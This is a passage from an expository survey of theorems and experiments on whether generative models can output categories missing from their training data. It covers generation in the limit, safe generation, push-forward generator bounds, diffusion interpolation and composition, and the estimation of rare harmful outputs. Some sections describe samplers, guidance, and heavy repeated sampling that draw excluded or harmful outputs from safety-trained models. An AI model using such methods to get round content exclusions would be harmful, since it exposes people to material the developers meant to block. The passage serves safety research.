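Kleinberg and Mullainathan use no probabilities. They define a language as any infinite set of strings and describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly picks a language K from a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, …, then reveals the strings of K one at a time so that each eventually appears. After each step, the algorithm must output a string in K that the adversary hasn't yet shown. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. It "generates in the limit" if, after some step, all its outputs are correct.

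In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version of the game, in which the algorithm must eventually name the language K. He proved that this is impossible in general, even for quite simple lists of languages. As in the even-length example, the algorithm can't distinguish K from a larger language that contains it, because every string it receives belongs to both.

Generating new members of the hidden set K is easier than identifying K. Suppose the candidates are all infinite sequences of whole numbers that increase by a constant step, some with a first member and some without. Once the adversary has shown 7 and 10, the algorithm can safely output 13, 16, 19 and so on, because every candidate that contains 7 and 10 also contains these. It can do this without determining whether 4 belongs to K. Similarly, if K is a convex region, every point between two known members is safe. This guarantee doesn't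 cover a region with a hole where the excluded category would be, because such a region is not convex.

Many lists have no such obviously safe strings, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan needed a more general method. They call a candidate critical if it contains every string the adversary has shown so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. Each critical candidate is therefore a subset of the critical one before it. K becomes critical after finitely many steps and stays critical, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K is ruled out once the adversary shows a string it lacks. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t candidates and outputs an unseen string from the last critical one. From some step on, this candidate is K or a subset of K, so every output is valid.

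The method works for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning a list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the languages that a finite grammar can describe form one such list. An algorithm can therefore learn from permitted examples alone, without feedback, never to leave the permitted set. But it may make any finite number of mistakes first, and it cannot detect when it has made the last one. The algorithm must also be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, and the list must contain the correct language, but a company that wants to exclude a category from an image model has no such list.

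### The price in breadth

The algorithm stays valid by generating from smaller and smaller sets, so it may end up covering only a small part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm could be valid and still cover all of K.

Kalavasis and colleagues answered no for most lists of candidates. They define a generator as having breadth if, as the number of examples grows, the set of strings it can produce comes to include every unseen string of K. If naming K is impossible for a given list, no generator in a broad class can have both validity and breadth. The class includes every program that writes one token at a time, as language models do. The proof turns a generator with both properties into a method for naming K. One can work out whether the generator can produce any given string, and comparing the answers with each candidate would eventually identify K, which Gold's theorem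 rules out. The result also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a list for which no generator of any kind has both properties.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity with breadth becomes possible for every countable list if the learner also receives examples of strings outside K, labelled as such. A dataset audit deletes examples of this kind, which prevents the model from copying them but also removes evidence that could show a learner where the boundary lies.

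How much breadth a valid generator must give up depends on how one measures breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, put the strings of K in a fixed order and ask what share of the first n the algorithm ever outputs, as n grows. They had earlier proved that half is always achievable, and that no algorithm can guarantee more because it may not repeat the adversary's examples. In the 2026 paper, they require good coverage in every large region of related strings, not just on average. For some lists, every generator that is eventually valid must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. This would mean that a model that reliably avoids the excluded category might also have to avoid whole areas of harmless content.

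Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow the algorithm to keep making mistakes, but only in a limited share of steps. For every share β above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve an error rate of β but nothing lower. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All these collections contain too many languages to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the results probably matter more to mathematicians than to developers.

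### Adding a harmful language

In all these games, a string is wrong only if it lies outside K. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second hidden set, the harmful language H, which may overlap with K. The adversary reveals strings from both, labelling them 1 if they come from K and 0 if they come from H. A string in the overlap will eventually appear with both labels, but may at first appear only with label 1. The algorithm must eventually output only unseen strings from K∖H, the part of K that is not harmful. If K∖H is empty or finite, it must instead output a special symbol that means "nothing safe to say".

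Generating safely is provably at least as hard as naming a language. Someone with an algorithm that always generates safely could use it to test whether a candidate language M is a subset of another candidate, N. They would run it with M as the true language and N as the harmful one, then check whether its output is in M but not in N. If M is a subset of N, no safe string exists, so every output fails the check. Otherwise, the algorithm should find a string that passes. With enough of these comparisons, they could sort the candidates so that smaller sets come before the larger sets that contain them. The first candidate on the sorted list that fits all the examples will eventually be K, the language the examples come from, which again contradicts Gold's theorem.

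Even with exact descriptions of K and H, no general method can tell whether K∖H contains a safe string. For example, let K be all the whole numbers, and let H be the same set, except that 0 belongs to H only if a certain computer program eventually stops. Then K∖H contains a safe string, 0, exactly when the program runs for ever, and no method can determine that for every program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) has a related theorem about filters. If no program can decide in every case whether an output breaks a policy, then a filter that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't establish that any of the blocked outputs would have been useful.

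The theorem on safe generation is less damaging to dataset audits than it may seem. Safe generation is difficult partly because harmful strings can first appear as ordinary members of K. The correct answer, K∖H, then seems to conflict with the data, and a method like Kleinberg and Mullainathan's would discard it. A perfect audit would remove the harmful strings before training, and the algorithm would see only K∖H. If this set is infinite and on the list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies and safe generation in the limit is possible, though still with the loss of breadth.

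Anastasopoulos and colleagues also identify cases in which safe generation is possible without an audit. In one, every possible pair of a true and a harmful language leaves infinitely many safe strings, so the algorithm can be cautious by assuming the smallest plausible K and the largest plausible H. In another, the algorithm can name the language for both lists, and an oracle can tell it whether one set minus another is empty. Neither of these last two conditions is enough without the other.

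Safe generation is also possible when only finitely many strings of K are harmful. The adversary eventually shows all of them, and from then on an algorithm that outputs only unseen strings can't produce them. A hash list of known abuse images is a finite set, but the category "sexual images of children" is practically unlimited. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safety is achievable when it is defined narrowly, while an overly broad definition of harm can by itself make the problem unsolvable. Some infinite categories are still easy to avoid, such as all strings that contain the word "bomb".

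### Worst cases and ordinary training

One bad case, such as the hidden list y or an adversary who adapts to the algorithm's outputs, is enough for an impossibility proof of this kind. The proof shows that no method works for every set of candidates, but real pictures and sentences may be much easier than the bad case. The positive theorems are about as far from practice. Their algorithms search through numbered lists of languages or find the best-fitting model in an entire class, whereas a developer adjusts one network in small steps and stops when the results are good enough.

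None of these theorems gives a failure rate for a real model. The closest thing to one is a result by Kalai and Vempala on false statements, which Kalavasis and colleagues summarise. Under certain assumptions about the data, a language model's rate of false statements is at least

R − m − 1/√n,

where R is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, m measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and n is the number of training examples. If a tenth of the facts appear only once, a well-calibrated model with plenty of data must output falsehoods about a tenth of the time, even if its training data contain none. But the formula counts all false statements together, and gives no rate for a particular excluded category. What a network does with a combination that is missing from its data depends on its architecture and on how the developer trains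 it, and neither appears in the formula.

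## A theorem on outputs between separated groups of training data

For one family of image generators, a theorem links the network itself to outputs that its training data lack. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) calls these generators push-forward models. A push-forward model draws a list of random numbers z and turns it into a picture g(z) with a single pass through a neural network g. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs) both work this way. In a GAN, a second network learns to distinguish g's pictures from real ones, while g learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. In a VAE, g is the decoder of an autoencoder, trained so that random values of z decode to plausible pictures.

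The random numbers come from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, so the possible values of z form one connected region. The network is a continuous function, so its output can't jump when z changes gradually. Suppose the training data contain small hearts and large hearts but nothing in between, and the generator produces both. Any path from a value of z that gives a small heart to one that gives a large heart must then pass through values that give neither. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that such outputs always have a probability above zero, though it could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

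### How much must fall into the gap

The answer depends on how sharply g can change. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the smallest number for which

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L × ‖z − z′‖

holds for all z and z′. If L is 10, two values of z that are 0.1 apart give outputs at most 1 apart. To cross a gap of width D, the generator needs a strip of the cloud at least D/L wide, and every z in the strip gives an output in the gap.

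Salmona and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into a probability. Let P(A) be the probability that an output falls in a set A, and let A_r contain everything within distance r of A. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Then

P(A_r) ≥ Φ(r/L + Φ⁻¹(P(A))).

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s about adding a margin of width s around a set of points in the cloud. A half-space, the part of the cloud on one side of a flat cut, gains the least from the margin of all sets with the same probability. A half-space with probability q ends at Φ⁻¹(q), so any set with probability q has probability at least Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(q)) once the margin is added. Let B be the set of z that the generator sends into A. Any z within r/L of B gives an output within r of A, so P(A_r) is at least the probability of B with a margin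 of r/L. Putting s = r/L and q = P(A) into the inequality gives the theorem. The number of pixels and the number of random inputs don't appear in it.

The minimum share of outputs in the gap can be derived from the theorem, although the paper doesn't state it in this form. Suppose two groups lie a distance D apart and the generator gives each of them probability q. Apply the theorem to both groups with r = D/2. The widened groups at most touch, so their probabilities add up to no more than 1, and the bound for each is at most one half:

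Φ(D/2L + Φ⁻¹(q)) ≤ 1/2.

Since Φ(0) = 1/2, it follows that Φ⁻¹(q) ≤ −D/2L, and therefore q ≤ 1 − Φ(D/2L). The share of outputs outside both groups is then

1 − 2q ≥ 2Φ(D/2L) − 1.

When D/L is small, this is about 0.4 × D/L. The table also gives the number of queries Q to obtain any output outside the groups, and the minimum from Salmona and colleagues' Corollary 5.

| D/L | Minimum share outside both groups | Q, at most | Minimum in Corollary 5 |
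|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3% | 7 | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 74 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.40% | 750 | 0.20% |

Corollary 5 gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the data give to any one set. For two equal groups of data, this distance is at least Φ(D/2L) − 1/2, half of the derived minimum. The corollary is weaker, but it is more general because it doesn't assume that the generator produces both groups equally often. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on such distances are not tight. An earlier theorem in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) gives almost the same 4% for a balanced GAN with D/L = 0.1.

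With more groups, more outputs must fall between them. If D/L is 0.1 and the groups take equal shares of the cloud, Tanielian and colleagues' bound for many groups is about 5% of outputs for a thousand groups and 18% for a million.

A generator can reduce the share of its outputs that fall in the gap by rarely producing one of the groups. With D/L = 0.1, a generator that produces one group 99% of the time needs to put only 0.24% of its outputs in the gap. GANs often fail this way in practice. Salmona and colleagues trained small models, including a VAE and a GAN, on 50,000 numbers drawn from two bell curves of width 1, centred at −10 and 10. To reproduce this distribution exactly, a push-forward model would need an L of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The VAE produced many numbers between the groups. The GAN produced few, but it failed to produce parts of both groups. Each put about as little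 in the middle as its L allowed. When the researchers capped the GAN's L at 1, it concentrated on one group. With higher caps, it began to produce both but became more likely to miss parts of them.

*Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result that needs no overall limit on L. For two equal groups, it implies that if a small share δ of a generator's outputs fall in the gap, the generator's average steepness at the values of z that land there must be at least about 0.4 × D/δ. If δ is one in a million, the average steepness is at least about 400,000 × D, and a rounding error of one ten-millionth in z can shift the output by 4% of the gap's width. Tam and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reproducing separate groups and keeping the calculation stable.

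### When the excluded category lies in the gap

The theorem applies if a developer deletes every medium-sized heart from a dataset that varies only in size, because the excluded category then lies in the gap between two groups. Most audits don't split the data in two. If the hearts also vary in colour and the developer deletes only the medium red ones, the generator can move from small red hearts to large red ones through blue ones. The permitted pictures still form one connected group, so D is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any outputs in the hole. The same is true if the excluded category is a combination in a corner of the data or lies beyond the data's range. The theorem therefore applies to some cases of interpolation but gives no minimum for composition or extrapolation.

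The theorem also doesn't distinguish between outputs in the gap, many of which are worthless. An output halfway between a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 is often just a smudge. Tanielian and colleagues describe the region between groups as low quality, and they improved several GANs by discarding outputs from values of z where g is steepest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because discarding values of z breaks up the connected cloud that the proof depends on. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes that a continuous generator can also shrink the region between groups by itself, but can't remove it.

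Salmona and colleagues consider it an open problem whether natural images form separate groups at all, and suggest that GANs may do well on photographs of celebrities because such pictures don't fall into well-separated groups. In a model that takes prompts, each prompt defines a different function from noise to outputs. If one prompt produces only small hearts and another only large ones, neither function has to produce outputs in the gap between them.

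### Why diffusion models largely escape

Salmona and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the same two bell curves, and it reproduced both with few outputs between them. They then trained a GAN, a VAE and a diffusion model on 10,000 noisy copies of each of two handwritten digits. The GAN and the VAE failed to reproduce the noisy digits. The diffusion model kept the two digits separate but generated them in the wrong proportions.

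The likely reason is that a diffusion model applies its network many times, and each pass can stretch distances a little further. Regmi and Li (2026), in *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion*, give a formula for flow-matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that follow a fixed path from noise to picture. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and the path has n equal steps, the constant of the whole process is at most

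(1 + L/n)ⁿ,

which approaches e^L as n grows. With L = 10, the limit is 11 for one step, 150 for four and about 15,000 for 128. For two equal groups at a distance of 1, the minimum share of outputs in the gap falls from 3.6% with one step to about 0.003% with 128.

Developers increasingly compress diffusion models into generators that need only one or a few steps, because these are much faster. The formula suggests that the theorem's minimum for outputs between groups is higher for the compressed versions than for the originals, but Regmi and Li say that experiments have yet to test this. The minimum isn't zero even with many steps, and a model can exceed it. Some diffusion models do produce outputs in gaps in their data.

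### Why the strict "never" fails whatever the data

Tam and colleagues exclude language models from their theorem, but a strict "never" fails for these anyway, because every token has a probability above zero. The reason is the softmax, the usual last step of the calculation, which turns a score s for each token into a probability:

probability of token k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_V)),

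where V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so even a token that scores 30 below the best one keeps some probability, though no more than about 10⁻¹³. The same is true of a network with random parameters that has never seen any data.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes how a tokenizer always splits a given passage into tokens in one standard way, so the other ways of splitting it don't normally occur in training. The model still gives each of them some probability, typically a small one. Cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling produces probabilities of exactly zero, as do some of the modified softmax functions that *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) discusses. But these zeros depend on the model's scores, which a dataset audit doesn't check.

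In its original form, a VAE adds a little Gaussian noise to every pixel of the decoded picture. As *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains, this gives every possible picture a positive probability density. The softmax similarly gives every possible text a positive probability. In practice the density can be extremely small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, moving a picture by 10 units in a given direction takes a draw 100 standard deviations from the centre, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Salmona and colleagues add that users often leave this noise out when they generate pictures, since it only makes the pictures grainy.

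Some generators can produce every possible output even though they add no noise after the starting noise. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves this for common diffusion models that turn starting noise into an image by a fixed rule. For almost all parameter settings, every image has some starting noise that leads to it, whatever the training data were. The main building block of these networks has the form x + f(N(x)), where N rescales its input to a bounded size and f is continuous, so f(N(x)) is also bounded. To reach a target y, one needs an x with x = y − f(N(x)). The right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some x in that ball satisfies the equation.

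For language models, the proof applies only when someone can set the input embeddings directly instead of typing text. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result on GPT-2, whose last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a New York Times article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. Their theorem doesn't show how likely such an input is, or that anyone could find one with a feasible amount of computation.

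### How small the probability is

Developers usually can't reduce the probability of unwanted outputs to exactly zero, so they need to know how small it is. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines its certificate as an upper bound on that probability. The acceptable bound depends on how heavily people use the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that at a million requests a day, a rate of one in a million still means an average of one harmful output a day.

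They put 313 harmful questions to five language models that developers had trained to answer safely. When they took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic classifier judged the answers, so some of those it flagged as harmful may be false alarms. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would be enough to give 63% of the questions at least one false alarm. The experiment also concerns suppression, since the models had been given safety training rather than trained without the harmful material.

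Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the test queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour. Its method can forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as the developer has tested.

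## Small experiments with a known gap in the data

When a commercial model produces something that its developer tried to exclude, the reason is often unclear, because the audit may have missed some examples. Researchers can remove this doubt by drawing the training pictures with a program whose settings determine exactly what the data contain. If the model then produces something the data lack, a missed example can't be the cause. Such an experiment tests the third condition, that a model can't produce what its data lack, separately from the audit. But the pictures are very simple and the models small, so nobody should expect a commercial system to show the same percentages.

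### Samples between clusters

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They counted a generated number as impossible if it lay more than six standard deviations from every centre, which would happen about once in 500 million draws from the bell curves themselves. When they drew 100 million numbers from the trained model, some fell in the empty stretches between neighbouring centres. They call this mode interpolation, a mode being a peak or cluster in the data.

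The cause is the network's estimate of the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the data's probability. A diffusion model uses the score to decide which way to move a point at each denoising step. For two equally common bell curves centred at −a and a, with standard deviation s, the score at x is

(a × tanh(ax/s²) − x) / s²,

where tanh is a function that switches from −1 to 1 around zero. With a = 0.5 and s = 0.05, which matches two neighbouring curves in the experiment, the score jumps from about −189 at x = −0.01 to 189 at x = 0.01. A point slightly left of the middle should therefore move quickly to the left cluster, and a point slightly right of it to the right one. The trained network had learned a smoother curve, which changes gradually. Near the middle its push is too weak, and some points never reach a cluster before the denoising ends. When Aithal and colleagues replaced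 the network with the exact score, they saw no mode interpolation at all.

The rate fell with more training data (the range tested was 25,000 to 500,000 numbers) or more denoising steps. It also fell as the gap widened. When the third bell curve was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. This is the opposite of the push-forward theorem, in which a wider gap means a higher minimum. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a square grid, samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. A gap in the data is therefore most likely to be filled when the permitted examples on either side are close together and few.

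Aithal and colleagues then trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of shapes. Each picture had three columns, reserved for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with a probability of one half. No picture could contain the same shape twice. About 5% of the model's outputs broke this rule, for example by showing two squares. At that rate, Q is 59.

Inside the network, the pictures with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom, so Aithal and colleagues classify them as interpolation. They used a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. One could also describe two squares as a composition of a high square and a low one, or as an extrapolation from at most one square to two. An auditor who sees only the dataset can't tell which description matches how the model represents the pictures internally.

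The researchers found the same kind of error when they trained a model on 5,000 real photographs of hands. It drew some hands with six to eight fingers. It also drew hands with too few, but the data may explain some of those, because the people in the photographs had opened and closed their fingers for the camera.

Many of the impossible outputs can be detected because the network's running estimate of the finished picture fluctuates more than usual while it generates them. Aithal and colleagues discarded outputs with large fluctuations, which removed 95% of the impossible shape pictures and kept 95% of the others. This would reduce the rate of impossible pictures from 5% to about 0.3% and raise Q from 59 to about 1,080. But this filtering is a form of suppression, so it doesn't protect an open-weight model.

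### Mild smiles from extreme faces

Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider gap in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, where "zero-shot" means that the model had no examples of the intermediate values. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which smiles are labelled only as present or absent, and tried to remove every mild smile.

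To filter the pictures, the researchers first trained a classifier on the whole collection and kept the pictures whose labels it predicted with high confidence. They then trained five more classifiers on different parts of this selection and kept only the pictures whose labels all five predicted with high confidence. From these they took the 60,000 most extreme. They define extreme as within 0.1 or 0.2 of either end of a smile-strength scale from 0 to 1, which leaves a gap of 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle.

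Deschenaux and colleagues trained the diffusion model in the usual way but changed how it generates pictures. Ordinary classifier guidance steers each denoising step towards pictures that a classifier would assign to one requested class. They steered towards "smiling" and "not smiling" at the same time, using a guidance classifier that had also learned only from extreme faces. A separate classifier then scored 10,000 outputs for smile strength. The table compares the distribution of these scores with an even one, for which both measures would be zero.

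| Pictures | Mean squared error | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.56 | 3.17 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.64 | 3.50 |
| Guidance towards both classes, strength 30 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Guidance towards both classes, strength 75 | 0.065 | 0.19 |

The stronger guidance produced more pictures with visible flaws. Neither measure counts mild smiles directly, and a classifier may also give a middling score to a face it can't classify. But the outputs the researchers show with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 are recognisable faces with slight smiles. The method also worked for age and hair colour.

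With the ordinary sampler, the model stayed close to its training data. Deschenaux and colleagues report intermediate outputs from this sampler only for hair colour, where 28 of 10,000 pictures scored between 0.2 and 0.8. Most of these showed brown hair, although the training set was meant to contain only blond and black. The rate of 28 in 10,000 gives a Q of about 1,070, and the changed sampler makes Q far smaller. A developer who tested only the ordinary sampler would greatly underestimate what the same parameters can produce.

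Some mild smiles may have remained in the data. Deschenaux and colleagues estimate that about five remain among the 60,000 pictures. They assume that each of the five classifiers is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, so all five are wrong about a picture with probability 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008. The independence is doubtful, because a face that confuses one classifier will probably confuse the others too. A manual check gives a safer bound. The researchers looked at 500 random pictures from each class and judged all of them clear cases. By the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of the pictures, or roughly 180 of the 60,000, could still show mild smiles.

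Their test with drawn pictures removes this doubt. Each training picture shows one small white circle on a black background. If 0 is the left edge and 1 the right, the circle's centre is always between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. With guidance towards "left" and "right" together, an average of 78% of the outputs over ten runs had a circle in the empty middle. An even spread would put only 60% there. About another 4% had no circle or two circles. The model certainly produced what its data lacked, though again only with a sampler designed to find such outputs.

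Deschenaux and colleagues found that diffusion models struggled to fill in some kinds of continuous change, such as an object rotating in three dimensions.

### When allowed pictures determine the forbidden one

Experiments on composition leave out a combination but keep its parts. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give a precise condition for this case. Suppose that a picture has K components, described by settings z₁ to z_K, and that a fixed rule C assembles them:

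f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where φ_k draws component k. The training data have compositional support for a set of pictures if every setting of every component in that set also occurs somewhere in the training data, in whatever company.

The simplest rule adds two components, f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂). Let a₀ and b₀ be settings that occur in the training data together, and suppose that a occurs only with b₀, and b only with a₀. Then

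f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀).

The three pictures on the right are all in the training data, and together they determine the missing one exactly. Wiedemer and colleagues prove a more general theorem that also covers objects partly hiding one another. Under this theorem, a model that reproduces the training pictures perfectly must also draw every unseen combination correctly if it uses the correct assembly rule, the data have compositional support, each component is visible in enough different contexts, and some technical conditions such as smoothness hold. Such a model can draw the excluded combination even after a perfect audit has removed every example of it, provided the audit leaves its parts in the data.

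An ordinary network may not have the correct rule for assembling a picture from its parts. Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks, an ordinary one and one with the rule built in, to draw pairs of small shapes from exact descriptions. In the training pictures, one shape mostly stayed fixed while the other varied. The network with the built-in rule explained 95.7% of the variation in pictures like those in training and 95.1% over all combinations. The ordinary network explained 94.8% of the variation in pictures like those in training, but over all combinations it did worse than always drawing the average picture.

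Wiedemer and colleagues also removed a range of positions for one shape, between 0.14 and 0.46 on the horizontal axis. Even the network with the built-in rule then made large errors in that range. This result is compatible with the circles that Deschenaux and colleagues found in the middle of the picture, because they counted a circle anywhere in the gap, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues asked for an accurate picture at a specified position. For an excluded category, Deschenaux and colleagues' test is usually the relevant one, since a wrong detail doesn't make a forbidden picture harmless.

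### Unseen combinations in diffusion models

Diffusion models can learn to combine attributes without a built-in rule. In the main experiment of *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, the training pictures showed large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. By about the 20th pass through the data, the model could draw combinations that differed from a training picture in one attribute, such as a large blue triangle. Around the 40th pass, it suddenly learned to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training picture in at least two attributes.

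The researchers explain the suddenness by multiplication. If a model has a chance p of learning each attribute in any one training step, the probability that it has learned all n attributes after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If a model has a 50% chance of producing each of three attributes correctly, it has a 12.5% chance of producing all three together. At 90% each, the chance rises to 73%. A developer who finds no forbidden combinations when testing a half-trained model may therefore find some after a little more training.

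The paper also measured how many examples a model needs to learn an attribute. The model learned to change colour after about 10 pictures of large blue circles, but the threshold for changing shape was higher. The team concludes that developers may not need a perfect filter if they can keep the number of examples of a harmful concept below its threshold. That wouldn't stop a model from combining familiar attributes, since the model drew small blue triangles without having seen any.

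Models fail to combine attributes in new ways when one attribute always appears with another in the training data. In another of the paper's datasets, the only small shapes were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing pictures made it forget other things it had learned. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in video. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square in the opening frames into a ball.

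Models generate unseen combinations better when their training data are more varied. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which four of eight types of object fall and collide, which gives 70 possible sets of four. They kept 10 sets for testing. When they increased the training data from 6 sets (600,000 videos) to 60 sets (six million), the share of test videos with implausible motion fell from 67% to 10%. The models had an advantage because the first frame already showed the objects, so they only had to continue the scene. Training also included every pair of object types, even with only 6 sets.

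### Theory of when diffusion models combine

Some recent theory treats composition as arithmetic on scores. Let P₀ be the distribution of pictures of empty rooms, P₁ of rooms with a couch and P₂ of rooms with a painting. If the two objects don't affect each other, the distribution of rooms with both is proportional to P₁ × P₂ / P₀, and its score is the score of P₁ plus the score of P₂ minus the score of P₀. This has the same form as the sum of three allowed pictures above. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this arithmetic can combine models trained on pictures of single objects to draw several objects at once, provided that the objects' locations don't overlap.

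*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested models on rendered scenes of simple objects, asking for more objects than any training picture contained. Only some models succeeded. Those models had local scores, meaning that the score at each pixel depended only on a few other pixels and on the relevant part of the request. When the researchers forced a failing model to use local scores, it succeeded too.

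Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, found more serious obstacles. A network learns accurate scores only where it has training data, and an unseen combination may lie where it has almost none. In one test with two-dimensional bell curves, samples generated with exact scores were 0.11 from the target distribution on a standard distance measure. With scores learned from 10,000 examples, the distance was 0.39. A method meant to correct the sampling increased it to as much as 2.8 because it amplified the network's errors.

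Soiffer and colleagues also trained models on generated pictures of rooms in which couches and a second object rarely appeared together. When the second object was a painting, which hangs on the wall away from the couch, the samples occasionally contained both. When it was a coffee table, which competes with the couch for floor space, the samples never contained both, and many were badly distorted. Just under 2% of the training pictures did contain the pair, so this is not a perfect known-gap experiment, but the failure is more striking because the training data included examples. Soiffer and colleagues restrict their conclusion to plain diffusion models and suggest that models working in a learned latent space may combine objects better. Most commercial image models work this way.

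### Beyond the range of the data

The clearest evidence in favour of audits comes from tests of extrapolation. Kang and colleagues trained video models on up to three million simulations of moving balls, with speeds and sizes inside a fixed range. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to continue the video. For a ball in steady motion, the largest of the three main models had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010, and 0.427 outside it. Neither more data nor larger models consistently reduced the error outside the range. For one model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

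Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of learning the law of motion. For example, after training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction. The recognition models that Schott and colleagues tested behaved similarly, guessing close to the training average. But a large error doesn't prove that the output returned to the permitted range, because a model can get an excluded speed wrong and still produce another excluded speed.

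Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, prompted three released video generators for specific physical values, such as a given strength of gravity, and measured what the videos showed. In every case where they could estimate a response, the measured value did not follow the request, even for common values. In two of the models, it depended mostly on the random seed that starts the generation. Because the training data are unknown, the test can't show how the models behave where data are missing. But it does show that a model may fail to follow a request for reasons unrelated to missing data, and that a test with one seed may miss outputs that another seed would produce.

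### Which absences are fragile

A model is more likely to produce an excluded category when the parts of that category are common in the data, appear separately and are each combined with many other things. Collecting more permitted data can then make the model better at producing the excluded combination. In a typical web collection, pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults both meet these conditions. A model can also produce excluded values that lie between two nearby groups in the data, although it may rarely do so until somebody changes the sampler.

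A model is less likely to output an excluded category when a part the category requires never occurs in the data, when one of its parts always appears with something else, or when the excluded value lies far outside the observed range. Many dangerous capabilities may fit one of these cases, but to rely on this, a developer would have to know which parts the model needs, and nobody has a list of settings to check for text or photographs.

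Even when a diffusion model doesn't produce a missing category on its own, outside guidance can make it do so. Deschenaux and colleagues painted green patches over the lips in photographs and trained a classifier to recognise them. Guided by this classifier, their diffusion model produced faces with green lips, although its training data contained none. New samplers can also expand what an existing model produces. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes one that generates combinations absent from the training data without retraining the model. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't know which samplers people will later use with it.

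## Image models trained after every flagged image was removed

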